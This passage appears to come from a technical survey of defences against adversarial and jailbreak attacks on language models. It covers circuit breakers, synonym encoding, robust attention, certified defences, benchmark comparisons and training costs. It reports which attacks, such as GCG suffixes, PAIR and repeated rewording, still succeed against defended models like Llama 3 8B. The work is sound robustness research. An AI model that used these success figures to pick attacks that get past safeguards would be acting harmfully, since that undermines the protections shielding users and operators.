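### Redirecting harmful internal states

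Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, change the training objective of full-size chat models. The reasoning is that many prompts can jailbreak a model, but each works only if the model enters internal states that lead to harmful text. A developer who disrupts those states may not need to find the prompts.

The main version of the method, representation rerouting, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. Let h₀ be the original model's internal state at some point in a text and h the new model's state at the same point. On harmful text, training reduces

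max(0, cos(h₀, h)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two states point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original state were (3, 4), training would reward a move to (4, −3), where the cosine is 0. The layers that follow then receive something very different from what they normally use to continue a harmful answer. On harmless text, training instead minimises the distance ‖h₀ − h‖, which keeps ordinary behaviour close to the original.

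The two parts of the rerouting objective resemble the away and retention terms in adversarial training for language models. However, rerouting has no inner loop that searches for attacks, and its away term acts on the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities.

Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the opening of a harmful answer and compared its internal states with and without circuit breakers. Cosine similarity showed that the states had changed direction, which was the aim of the training. Their norms also often grew much larger, although the loss did not directly control them. These changes are large enough for a developer to detect when the circuit breaker has activated.

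A simpler alternative is to leave the model unchanged, monitor its internal states for signs of harmful content, and stop the reply when those signs appear. Zou and colleagues tested this method, called harmfulness probing. Unlike rerouting, it doesn't change what the model can do with its internal states.

The choice of training examples still affects which harmful inputs activate circuit breakers. When Zou and colleagues left refusals out of the examples of behaviour to preserve, the model became more robust but lost some of its general ability. The larger doubt is about robustness to attackers who can perturb embeddings without limit. Zou and colleagues reported high robustness to such attacks, but Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, present evidence that this robustness may be overestimated.

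## The case for changing the model's structure or its input

Adversarial training and objective-based defences don't restrict which words an attacker can substitute. An attacker can still replace "good" with "decent" to flip a label, and the defence works only if the model has learned to give the same output for both. Structural defences make some substitutions ineffective. If "good", "fine" and "decent" all enter the network as the same vector, swapping one for another has no effect, so training against those swaps is unnecessary. However, the model then can't distinguish the three words even when the difference matters.

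Researchers have made such changes at every stage, from the input words to a vote among several trained models. They ran most of the tests below between 2019 and 2024 on BERT and on older, smaller networks, so the figures are historical.

### One code for all synonyms

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, place an encoder in front of the classifier. It replaces each word with a code shared by its synonyms, which is usually the most common word among them. Two words count as synonyms if they lie within 0.5 of each other in a separate set of embeddings designed to keep antonyms apart, and each word has at most ten synonyms. The encoder works through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least:

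1. If a word has no code yet, give it the code of its closest synonym that has one. If none has one, the word becomes its own code.
2. Give the same code to all of the word's synonyms that still lack one.

The classifier then trains as usual on encoded text. The order in which words are encoded matters because two synonyms of the same word may not be synonyms of each other. Suppose "decent", "good", "great" and "superb" form a chain in which each word is a synonym only of its neighbours. If the encoder starts with "good", all four words get the code "good", and the classifier can't distinguish "decent" from "superb". If it starts with "decent" and then takes "superb", the chain splits in the middle, so an attacker can change the model's input by replacing "good" with "great". When Wang and colleagues shuffled the encoding order in tests on film reviews, their models became much less robust.

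Wang and colleagues' main test used PWWS, a query-based attack that swaps in synonyms greedily, much as TextFooler does. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 40.7% with ordinary training, 52.2% with adversarial training and 89.3% with synonym encoding. The encoding lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2.8 points. But the adversarially trained baseline was weak. Text attacks were so slow that the researchers generated altered texts equal to only 10% of the training set and retrained the model on those.

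In 2021, Wang and colleagues, largely the same group, revisited the comparison with the gradient-scored synonym swap described earlier. This attack was fast enough to create a new adversarial text for every example during training. On news articles, a small convolutional network trained this way had 88.0% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 80.5% for synonym encoding. Under the gradient-based attack, the figures were 88.0% and 78.5%. The gap was smaller on recurrent networks, and on one dataset synonym encoding was slightly ahead. Synonym encoding's large lead in 2019 therefore owed much to the weaker form of adversarial training it was compared with.

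### Moving synonyms together

Giving synonyms a single code is an all-or-nothing decision, which works badly for words with several meanings. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, adjust the embeddings instead. Their method, FTML, adds a loss for each word w in the training text:

(average distance from w to its synonyms) − (average of min(distance, α) from w to some random words) + α.

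The first term pulls synonyms together, and the second pushes other words away until they are α apart. In the one-word classifier, the synonyms of "good" are "fine" and "decent", which are 0.316 and 0.632 away from it, an average of 0.474. If α is 1 and the two random words are 0.5 and 2.0 away, the second distance is capped at 1, so the two average 0.75 and the loss is 0.474 − 0.75 + 1 = 0.724. Training can reduce the loss by moving "fine" and "decent" closer or by moving the nearer random word away, but moving the distant one further away doesn't change it.

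Without the push, words that share any meaning collapse into one cluster, and Yang and colleagues found that clean accuracy was lowest in this case. The push lets a word stay close to one group of synonyms and moderately close to another. After training, "substantial" was on average 0.0004 from one group, 3.85 from a second group with a related meaning and 6.69 from an unrelated group.

The adversarially trained baseline for BERT was ASCC, whose inner loop perturbs a word by mixing the embeddings of its synonyms. Under the PWWS attack on film reviews, accuracy was 16.6% with no defence, 65.1% with ASCC, 72.3% with synonym encoding and 81.2% with FTML. On clean text, accuracy was 91.3% with FTML and 81.3% with ASCC. On smaller networks, the baselines also included the 2021 method of Wang and colleagues. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and attack, another defence beat FTML only once,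 by 0.1 points, although some adversarially trained models were more accurate on clean text.

The most persuasive experiment for changing the model's structure came from Yang and colleagues. They took the embeddings that FTML had learned on a convolutional network, froze them and trained a recurrent network on top in the ordinary way. The recurrent network's accuracy under the PWWS attack was 80.2%, compared with 1.9% with standard embeddings. Nearly all of the protection was therefore in the embedding table, and the rest of the network needed no special training.

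However, this protection depends on knowing the attacker's synonyms. Yang and colleagues gave the attacks and the defences the same synonyms, defined as the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5. None of their four attacks used gradients or tried words outside the list. Synonym encoding's accuracy on BERT fell from 89.3% in its original test to 72.3% in theirs, which they attribute to the attacker having eight synonyms per word instead of four. Another difficulty is that BERT splits rare words into pieces that have no synonyms of their own, so Yang and colleagues roughly doubled its vocabulary to almost 60,000 entries. When they added fewer words, accuracy under attack fell to as low as 64.7%.

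### Projecting back towards natural text

A defence that works deeper in the network needs no synonym list. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, start from a conjecture about images that natural inputs occupy a thin region of the representation space, called a manifold, and that adversarial examples tend to leave it. They tested this on text using the single vector that a language model such as BERT computes for a whole passage. Attacked film reviews were clearly further from the manifold than the originals, but reviews with a similar share of words randomly swapped for synonyms were not, so replacing words doesn't in itself move a text off the manifold.

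Textual Manifold Defense (TMD) moves each vector back before the classifier reads it. During training, a generator G learns to imitate the vectors of natural texts from two inputs, random noise z and a code c that selects one of several clusters. When a new text arrives with vector t, the defence takes three steps:

1. A second network Q estimates which cluster t belongs to, which fixes c.
2. The defence draws several random values of z and computes G(z, c) for each.
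3. It passes the result nearest to t to the classifier and discards t itself.

The clusters are essential because a generator with only continuous noise as input must produce one connected region, including the gaps between clusters, where natural texts don't occur. When Nguyen and Luu used such a generator, BERT's accuracy on film reviews under BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from a language model, fell from 33.7% to 4.3%.

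Trying more values of z brings the result closer to t, but trying too many made the models slightly less robust. Searching for the best z by gradient descent did no better than random sampling. Nguyen and Luu suspect that closer matches come from improbable values of z and may lie off the true manifold. A projection that reproduced every vector perfectly would also reproduce the attack.

Their adversarially trained baselines were ASCC and DNE, a similar method that considers a wider range of synonyms. Under TextFooler on news articles, BERT's accuracy was 27.9% with no defence, 31.4% with ASCC, 33.6% with DNE and 50.0% with TMD. TMD beat both baselines in 24 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It fell furthest behind on film reviews with XLNet, another pre-trained language model, where accuracy under PWWS was 25.3% with TMD and 42.9% with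 DNE.

All three attacks were standard query-based attacks, and none was designed to defeat a projection. An attacker who knows about the generator could look for texts that end up in the wrong cluster, or whose nearest natural vector has the wrong label. The random draws of z may also make the model's scores noisy, which could cause gradient masking.

### Attention that discounts outliers

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, change the attention layers, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. (This is not the group that built TextGrad.) An attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors v_j, one per token,

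z = Σ a_j v_j,

where the attention weights a_j add up to 1. This average is also the point z that minimises Σ a_j ‖v_j − z‖². Because the distance is squared, a token's pull on z grows in proportion to how far away it is, so an attacker who moves one token far enough can move the output as well. Statisticians have long known that averages are sensitive to outliers in this way, and they have alternatives in which distant points count for less.

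ProTransformer uses one of these alternatives and approximates its solution by repeating the update

z ← Σ a_j w_j v_j / Σ a_j w_j, with w_j = max(1/‖v_j − z‖ − 1/γ, 0).

The extra weight w_j shrinks with distance and reaches zero at γ. Suppose four tokens have equal attention weights and the one-number values 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 9, and an attack produced the 9. Ordinary attention outputs their average, 3. If the update starts from 3 with γ = 4, the attacked token is 6 away and gets no weight, while the others get about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.31. One update moves the output to about 1.03, close to the untouched tokens' average of 1.0.

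The formula uses only quantities the model already computes, so a developer can add it to a trained model without retraining, although the threshold γ may need tuning. Hou and colleagues usually apply three updates per layer, which raised BERT's average running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds. On news articles, they compared the method with FreeLB, TAVAT, and a BERT model trained on texts produced by the same attack used in the test. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent. The DeepWordBug attack changes the spelling of words.

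| BERT with | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.7 | 31.7 | 37.5 | 43.1 |
| FreeLB | 38.0 | 42.8 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| TAVAT | 36.2 | 39.2 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| Training on the test attack | 42.1 | 56.1 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| ProTransformer | 39.2 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 56.2 |
| ProTransformer and training on the test attack | 56.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

ProTransformer alone was roughly level with FreeLB, a good result for a change that involves no training. Adding robust attention to an adversarially trained model (last row) raised its accuracy under every attack, by 4.6 to 18.6 points, so the two approaches seem to correct partly different weaknesses. The benefit varies by model, however. RoBERTa gained 11.4 points against TextFooler but only 1.8 against TextBugger.

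Robust attention may help less than the outlier argument suggests, because an attack that replaces many words with near-synonyms may shift many vectors slightly without making any an outlier. The update would then have little to remove. None of the four attacks in the table uses gradients or deliberately keeps its changes below the threshold. Hou and colleagues did use PGD on image classifiers, where accuracy at a limit of 4/255 per pixel rose from 1.8% to 48.1%.

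Hou and colleagues also tested robust attention on Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023. GCG suffixes optimised on the ordinary Vicuna succeeded on only 1.8% of requests against the version with robust attention. This is weak evidence of how well the defence resists an attacker who optimises the suffix on the defended model, a harder test that they ran separately.

### Voting across embedding sizes

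Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, combine several models without changing any of them. They trained ten recurrent classifiers whose embeddings had between 100 and 1,100 numbers per word, then attacked each with a method based on TextFooler. On film reviews, the 100-number model correctly classified 26% of the texts built to fool it, while the other nine scored between 69% and 82% on the same texts. The pattern held even between models with 1,000 and 1,050 numbers per word. In an ensemble of three or five models with different embedding sizes, the other members should therefore outvote the one that the attack targets.

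The ensembles scored between 64% and 86% on the attacked reviews, well above any model's score on the reviews built against it. The benefit comes from attacking one model and testing another, and doesn't seem to come from voting. On the texts built against the 100-number model, the ensembles scored 65% and 68%, lower than all nine single models that the attack had not targeted. Chattopadhyay and colleagues never attacked an ensemble directly, although an attacker who could query one would run the same search on its combined scores.

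It is also unclear whether embedding size is responsible. Each model had its own embeddings and training run, and the experiment did not compare models with the same embedding size but different random starting points. Such models might resist attacks designed for each other just as well. The experiment included no adversarially trained model, so it gives no evidence for preferring an ensemble to adversarial training.

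### Proofs over word substitutions

None of the results so far is guaranteed to hold against a better attack. Certified defences provide that guarantee, and there have been two main ways to get it for text.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take under any combination of listed substitutions. In the one-word classifier, the embeddings of "good", "fine" and "decent" have first numbers between 0.4 and 1.0 and second numbers between 0.3 and 0.6. The score is twice the first number minus the second, so it must be at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. This is positive, so the label must stay favourable for all three words.

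The true minimum is 0.5, the score of "decent". The bound is lower because it combines the first number of "decent" with the second number of "fine", and no word has both. If w were (2, −1.5), all three words would still have positive scores, but the bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail. Each further layer widens ranges that are already too wide. Training can partly correct this by minimising the highest loss the bounds allow, which makes the bounds much tighter.

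The guarantee covers every position in the text at once, so it also holds against future attacks, as long as they stay within the list. The method competes well with adversarial training on a convolutional network. In tests by Yang and colleagues on film reviews, its accuracy under PWWS was 75.9%, compared with 74.0% for ASCC and 63.6% for the method of Wang and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was 81.7%, about three points below both of those methods and eight below an undefended network.

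Interval training works less well on deeper and recurrent networks. Wang and colleagues report that a recurrent network hardly converged with it. On a set of questions sorted by topic, the network's clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 75.1% for ordinary training. The method gave no usable result for BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth, as *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) explains.

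Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. *SAFER* (2020) replaces the words of a text at random with words from a set attached to each one, classifies many such versions and returns the most common label. Let g(X, c) be the probability that a random version of text X gets the label c. A permitted substitution can change this probability by at most some amount q. The label y is therefore safe if, for every other label c,

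g(X, y) − q ≥ g(X, c) + q.

With two labels at 90% and 10%, the proof succeeds for q = 0.3, because subtracting 30 points from the first label leaves 60%, and adding 30 points to the second gives only 40%. It fails for q = 0.45, where the same steps give 45% and 55%. The defender needs to examine only the original text, not its trillions of variants, and can apply the method to a network of any depth, including BERT.

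Keeping q small is difficult. Suppose a word and its synonym each draw random replacements from a set of ten words, and the two sets share nine. Swapping one word for the other changes the probability of any label by at most 10 points, but ten such swaps can change it by up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 points, which is too much for any proof. The sets therefore need to overlap heavily, so they must include words that are only distantly related. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, this links many words with unrelated meanings, and SAFER gained some robustness but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of film reviews and 90.58% of business reviews, about seven points more than the next best method in each case. Every prediction also takes many runs of the model, and the proof holds only with high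 confidence because the probabilities are estimated from samples.

Random replacement can also be useful without a proof. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) criticises synonym encoding for training on only one fixed version of each text, and proposes substituting random synonyms during training instead. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, creates several randomly changed versions of a chatbot's prompt and combines the replies. Hou and colleagues found that adding SmoothLLM could make Vicuna with robust attention more resistant to transferred GCG suffixes.

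In Nguyen and Luu's tests with BERT on film reviews, SAFER was 39.1% accurate under TextFooler, compared with 23.0% for DNE. On business reviews under BERT-Attack, SAFER was 23.7% accurate and DNE 43.8%. BERT-Attack chooses words that fit the context, and it can choose words that aren't on the defender's list, which SAFER's certificate doesn't cover. Nguyen and Luu also cite 2021 experiments by Li and colleagues in which certified defences became much less effective when the attacker used a different synonym set. The tests of S-GBT, a certified defence from 2026, also rely on a fixed choice of synonyms.

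## What direct comparisons found

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose their own attacks, attack limits and rival methods, so results from different papers are rarely comparable. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences for text classifiers on the same tests, and a modified form of adversarial training performed best. In a similar benchmark by Wang and Lin four years later, adversarial training did little better than no defence. For generative models, the closest equivalent is a comparison by Hu and colleagues on Llama 3 8B.

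### FreeLB++ in first place

Li and colleagues first ran five query-based attacks on an undefended BERT to set limits on the attacker. They then compared the defences under three of these attacks: TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. The attacker could try up to 50 synonyms per word, and the altered text had to score at least 0.84 on a standard measure of similarity to the original. The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in news articles, which averaged 44 words, and 10% in film reviews, which averaged 208. The query limit was 50 times the number of words in the text, or about 2,200 for a typical news article. The defenders could not see the attacker's synonym list.

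The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, for nine of the eleven defences. "Altered texts" means adding texts produced by an attack to the training data. RanMASK makes many copies of a text, hides random words in each (90% of the words for news articles), and averages the model's scores over the copies.

| BERT with | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-Attack |
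|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Altered texts | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD training | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 31.0 | 45.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

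FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own version of FreeLB. It drops the projection that keeps the perturbation inside a ball and takes more steps, 30 on news and 10 on reviews. Without the projection, a perturbation that starts with length d₀ and takes t steps of length α can reach a length of at most

d₀ + tα,

so the number of steps now controls how far the search can go.

Li and colleagues varied the radius on the news articles. FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a radius of 0.01, 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with 1. Removing the limit gave the same result as a radius of 1. PGD training's accuracy was 21.8%, 43.6% and 45.2% at the same three radii. A larger ball probably helps against word swaps because it contains more of the replacement words. In the one-word classifier, for example, increasing the radius around "good" from 0.5 to 0.7 brings "decent" into the ball.

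More steps helped only up to a point. Clean accuracy was highest at five steps, while accuracy under attack was highest at 30 steps for FreeLB and 10 for PGD training. Li and colleagues suggest that with too many steps, the perturbed examples become too unlike the originals to be useful for training.

FreeLB++'s lead depended on the attack. Under BERT-Attack on news, it came seventh of the eleven, behind ordinary FreeLB, and the larger radius didn't help FreeLB there either. Under BERT-Attack on reviews, it beat SAFER by 1.4 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 texts. Its results under TextFooler were much stronger. It also kept its clean accuracy, scoring 95.1% on news compared with 94.5% for the undefended model.

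### Objective-based and structural defences in first place

Wang and Lin compared three forms of adversarial training with four objective-based defences from earlier work and a variant of their own. The table gives their results, in percent, for BERT on the 1,821 test sentences of SST2.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 | 6.59 | 28.08 |
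| PGD training | 92.64 | 8.73 | 34.27 |
| FreeLB | 91.98 | 8.57 | 31.80 |
| TAVAT | 92.64 | 10.71 | 34.32 |
| Flooding-X | 89.84 | 11.64 | 30.37 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76 | 12.25 | 39.21 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21 | 15.54 | 39.37 |
| High-temperature training | 91.71 | 41.63 | 50.85 |

Under TextFooler, PGD training saved 39 more sentences than no defence, and high-temperature training saved 638 more. Wang and Lin's own variant, which adjusts the temperature for each example, raised accuracy only a little further, to 43.27%. The large gain therefore came from high-temperature training, Raina and colleagues' method, in which Wang and Lin had no special stake. High-temperature training also led on RoBERTa, with 45.63% accuracy against 9.23% for TAVAT, the best adversarially trained model. On DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the figures were 55.02% and 11.04%.

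Label smoothing's advantage over adversarial training was less consistent. When BERT had to judge whether two sentences from news stories meant the same thing, it scored 11.48% with FreeLB under the TextFooler attack, and no more than 6.32% with either form of label smoothing. High-temperature training scored 41.62% on that task but did not lead on some other tasks. On SciTail, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 52.02% with high-temperature training and 52.21% with TAVAT. On multiple-choice questions about social situations, RoBERTa scored 59.21% with high-temperature training, 62.33% with TAVAT and 57.98% with no defence.

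A structural defence also beat adversarial training on similar tests. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, proposed PuRe, which removes one direction from the vectors that the model's last layer computes for a sentence. If X is the matrix with one row per token and v is the unit vector along which the rows are largest overall, PuRe replaces X with

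X − (Xv)vᵀ.

Suppose a sentence has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), the parts in which the tokens differ. The method's inventors hypothesise that attackers exploit a few dominant directions, so a representation spread more evenly across directions should be harder to push across a decision boundary.

With PuRe, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on SST2 was 30.37%, compared with 12.63% for the best of PGD training, FreeLB and TAVAT. The margin varied a lot between tasks. On SICK, a set of sentence pairs, PGD training was only 1.5 points behind PuRe under TextFooler and slightly ahead under PWWS. PuRe helped Qwen2.5, a newer generative model, much less. Removing one direction raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.66% to 9.06%, and removing three raised it to 13.18%. Removing one direction gave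 no improvement under TextBugger or PWWS.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The two benchmarks contradict each other less than their rankings suggest, because neither tested the other's top-ranked defence. Li and colleagues compared adversarial training mainly with structural defences and did not test label smoothing, flooding or high-temperature training. Wang and Lin tested those methods but not FreeLB++, although they took their adversarial training settings from the software library that Li and colleagues had published.

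Those settings put adversarial training at a disadvantage. Wang and Lin used a starting perturbation of length 0.05, five steps of length 0.03 and a radius of 1. The perturbation could reach a length of at most 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20, so the radius never limited the search. With 30 steps of the same length, it could have reached 0.95. Wang and Lin had in effect removed the small radius, as FreeLB++ does, but kept the number of steps that Li and colleagues had found best for clean accuracy, not the number found best under attack.

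The number of steps can't fully explain the difference between the two benchmarks. Even with a radius of 0.01, FreeLB gained about 11 points over undefended BERT in the earlier benchmark, compared with 2 points in Wang and Lin's. Another likely cause is how many words the attacker could change. Wang and Lin ran the attacks at the default settings of TextAttack, a standard library, and Li and colleagues note that most text attacks set no limit on the share of words they change. In Li and Qiu's test of TAVAT, TextFooler had to change 17.3% of the words on average. Under a 10% limit, many of its successful attacks would have failed, and the same TAVAT model would have scored much better.

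Both settings have drawbacks. Replacing a third of a text's words may change its meaning, in which case a changed label isn't a failure. But a real attacker doesn't have to respect a benchmark's limit, and Li and colleagues admit that they set theirs partly because unlimited attacks were too difficult to defend against.

The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the task. The PuRe experiments used TextAttack's defaults too, and adversarial training still did well on SUBJ, where the model classifies sentences as objective or subjective. Accuracy there under TextFooler was 25.30% with ordinary training, 46.90% with PGD training and 50.25% with TAVAT. Adversarial training hardly helped on SST2, and PuRe did better than adversarial training on both datasets, with 67.85% accuracy on SUBJ.

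Unequal tuning probably explains some of the smaller gaps. Wang and Lin tried five strengths of label smoothing but only the library's default perturbation settings for PGD training, FreeLB and TAVAT. They used only one temperature, 10, for the high-temperature results, so the same objection doesn't apply to the 31-point lead over TAVAT in those results. Better-tuned adversarial training might close part of that gap, but nobody has shown on these benchmarks that it would close all of it.

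### Attacks without gradients

Wang and Lin ran both attacks in their benchmark as query-based attacks, so their results measure how well training on perturbed embeddings protects against word and character changes found by trial and error. The benchmark doesn't directly test which model would best withstand an attacker who can compute gradients on it. Li and colleagues' comparison, which used three attacks, and the PuRe experiments have the same limitation.

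The omission could affect the ranking in either direction. PGD training, FreeLB and TAVAT all train the model against gradient-chosen changes to its embeddings, so they might do better on a test that uses such changes. High-temperature training alters the confidence scores that TextFooler and TextBugger rely on, so an attack that doesn't need those scores might fool the model more easily. Hou and colleagues' gradient-based attack, TextGrad, could have supplied the missing test. They also used it to generate examples for adversarial training and report that this made models more robust.

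*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tested defences for a detector of machine-written text against the attack from A2T, which uses gradients only to choose which words to replace. The attack succeeded in 45.47% of attempts on a detector with ordinary training. Miyato and colleagues' label-free form of adversarial training reduced this to 29.12%, but TAVAT, another form, raised it to 54.64%. Against four defences that randomise the input, the success rate was between 6% and 15%. The lowest rate, 5.09%, was for the paper's own detector, which also uses adversarial training. On this task, the success rate depended more on the form of adversarial training than on whether a defence used it.

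### Llama 3 8B

Hu and colleagues tested generative models on 100 harmful requests. Their results directly compare circuit breakers, which change the objective without an inner loop, with three forms of adversarial training. The MixAT model is the version trained partly on GCG suffixes. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Attack | No defence | CAT | Latent adversarial training | MixAT | Circuit breakers |
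|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| PAIR | 30 | 13 | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Repeated random rewording | 99 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 56 |

GCG's success rates differ little between circuit breakers and adversarially trained models. With 100 requests, the difference between 3% and 4% is a single request, and even 9% isn't reliably worse. Repeated random rewording, however, succeeded on more than half of the requests against circuit breakers and on almost none against the adversarially trained models.

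The methods that train on gradient-chosen perturbations showed their clearest advantage against random rewording, an attack that uses no gradients, which is the opposite of what one might expect. That attack was by far the more successful one on the undefended model. A comparison that used only GCG would have ranked circuit breakers first, though by only one request.

Hu and colleagues trained and tuned the CAT model themselves but used the published versions of the other three defended models. They also changed CAT in ways that their early experiments favoured. As in FreeLB++, they removed the limit on the size of the perturbation, so the number of steps, here 20, determined how far it could go. CAT's small lead over latent adversarial training may be partly due to this extra work. The 56-point gap between CAT and circuit breakers is too large for tuning alone to explain, especially as the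 published version of latent adversarial training also reduced the success rate of random rewording to 0%.

Adversarial training was again effective on Qwen2.5 14B. GCG's success rate fell from 92% to 9% with CAT and 5% with MixAT, and random rewording's fell from 98% to 11% with CAT and 0% with MixAT. Hu and colleagues tested no circuit-breaker model of that size, so the comparison between the families of defence is based on one model. The comparison also applies only to some kinds of attack, since prompts written by a diffusion model defeated all four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on most requests.

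### When a defence can refuse

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3 8B to answer questions and check facts, so the goal was the same as for a classifier. Its hybrid combines three defences. The first rejects an input when the model is too uncertain about its first predicted token, the second trains the model to state whether it is sure of its answer, and the third is PuRe. A small network uses 31 features of the input and of the three models' behaviour to pick one model's answer.

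They compared the hybrid with FreeLB using word and character attacks from TextAttack, and reported accuracy only on the inputs that a model did not refuse. Only the hybrid refused any inputs, so the last column of the table multiplies its accuracy by the share of inputs it answered to give correct answers as a percentage of all attacked inputs.

| Dataset | No defence | FreeLB | PuRe alone | Hybrid, answered inputs only | Refused by hybrid | Hybrid, all inputs |
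|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 24.46 | 67.29 | 76.25 | 89.38 | 81.11 | 16.9 |
| HotpotQA | 50.99 | 43.76 | 76.30 | 79.85 | 89.96 | 8.0 |
| CSQA | 48.03 | 22.11 | 70.54 | 87.20 | 86.47 | 11.8 |
| SIQA | 40.60 | 65.03 | 75.51 | 94.06 | 96.81 | 3.0 |

The hybrid was the most accurate model on every dataset by the reported measure. But it gave fewer correct answers over all attacked inputs than FreeLB did on every dataset, and fewer than the undefended model. It refused far fewer unaltered inputs than altered ones, at most 22.15%, so it works mainly as a detector of altered text. That could be useful where a wrong answer would do serious harm and a person can handle the refusals, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering would usually succeed.

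FreeLB and PuRe can be compared more directly because both answer every input. PuRe did better on all four datasets, and FreeLB did worse than the undefended model on two. On CSQA, FreeLB scored 22.11%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute this to poor transfer from continuous perturbations to changes in actual tokens.

The FreeLB settings may also be to blame. Abouzaid and colleagues used three steps and a radius between 0.15 and 0.6, which Zhu and colleagues had chosen in the original paper for BERT and related models, whose embeddings may have a different scale. Some of the measurements look doubtful too. On HotpotQA the undefended model scored 44.00% on unaltered questions and 50.99% under attack, although an attack that searches for errors shouldn't raise accuracy. Wang and Lin worked on both the PuRe and the hybrid study, so the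 three recent classifier comparisons in which adversarial training trailed by a wide margin are not fully independent.

### What has to be equal

A fair comparison must give every attacker the same limits and every defender the same knowledge. Li and colleagues measured how much a defender gains from seeing the attacker's synonym list. On news articles attacked with TextFooler, this raised SAFER's accuracy from 31.8% to 46.6%, DNE's from 28.7% to 44.9% and ASCC's from 28.2% to 39.0%. These gains are larger than most of the differences between defences in their main results. FreeLB and high-temperature training don't use synonyms, so sharing the list favours defences that do.

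For a fair comparison, the attacker also needs comparable information from each model. SAFER can combine its results on the randomly changed versions of a text by averaging the scores or by counting votes. Under TextFooler, its accuracy on news was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to voting hindering the attack, because a single word swap often leaves the output unchanged and so gives the attacker no change in score to guide its search. They therefore used averaging for every defence of this kind. With voting, SAFER would have beaten FreeLB++ by 27 points.

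Each defence should get a similar amount of tuning, on data kept out of the final test. For adversarial training, the tuning has to cover the number and length of the steps as well as the radius. Hu and colleagues tuned their settings on CAT and then used most of them for their own method, which is a stricter test than tuning only the new method. The comparison should also include the strongest known version from each family, at similar clean accuracy, and count refusals the same way for every model.

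Repeated training runs are necessary too. The PuRe experiments and Wang and Lin's benchmark both tested BERT on the whole SST2 test set with the same attack library. With PGD training, accuracy under TextFooler was 12.63% in one and 8.73% in the other; with Flooding-X, it was 4.12% and 11.64%. Since results for the same method differ this much, a lead of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better. High-temperature training has a far larger lead on SST2, but a convincing test would compare it with FreeLB++ using properly tuned steps, under both a query-based attack and a gradient-based one adapted to each defence.

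## What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, and it can make a chat model refuse harmless requests. The extra computation depends mainly on the number of steps in the inner loop. The loss of usefulness is harder to predict and varies a lot between models and training settings.

### Counting the passes

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a standard approximation for the compute required by a pass through the network. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, a backward pass that computes only the gradient with respect to the input takes another. Computing the parameter gradients as well adds a third, so an ordinary training step takes three units.

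PGD training with K inner steps adds at least 2K units to the 3 units of an ordinary step, because each inner step needs a forward pass and an input gradient. With K = 5 the total is 13 units, or 4.3 times an ordinary step. A program that computes the parameter gradients in every inner step and then discards them uses 18 units, or 6 times. FreeLB keeps these gradients for the update, so it needs 3K units, which is 15 units, or 5 times, at K = 5. By this count, FreeLB saves little unless it takes fewer steps.

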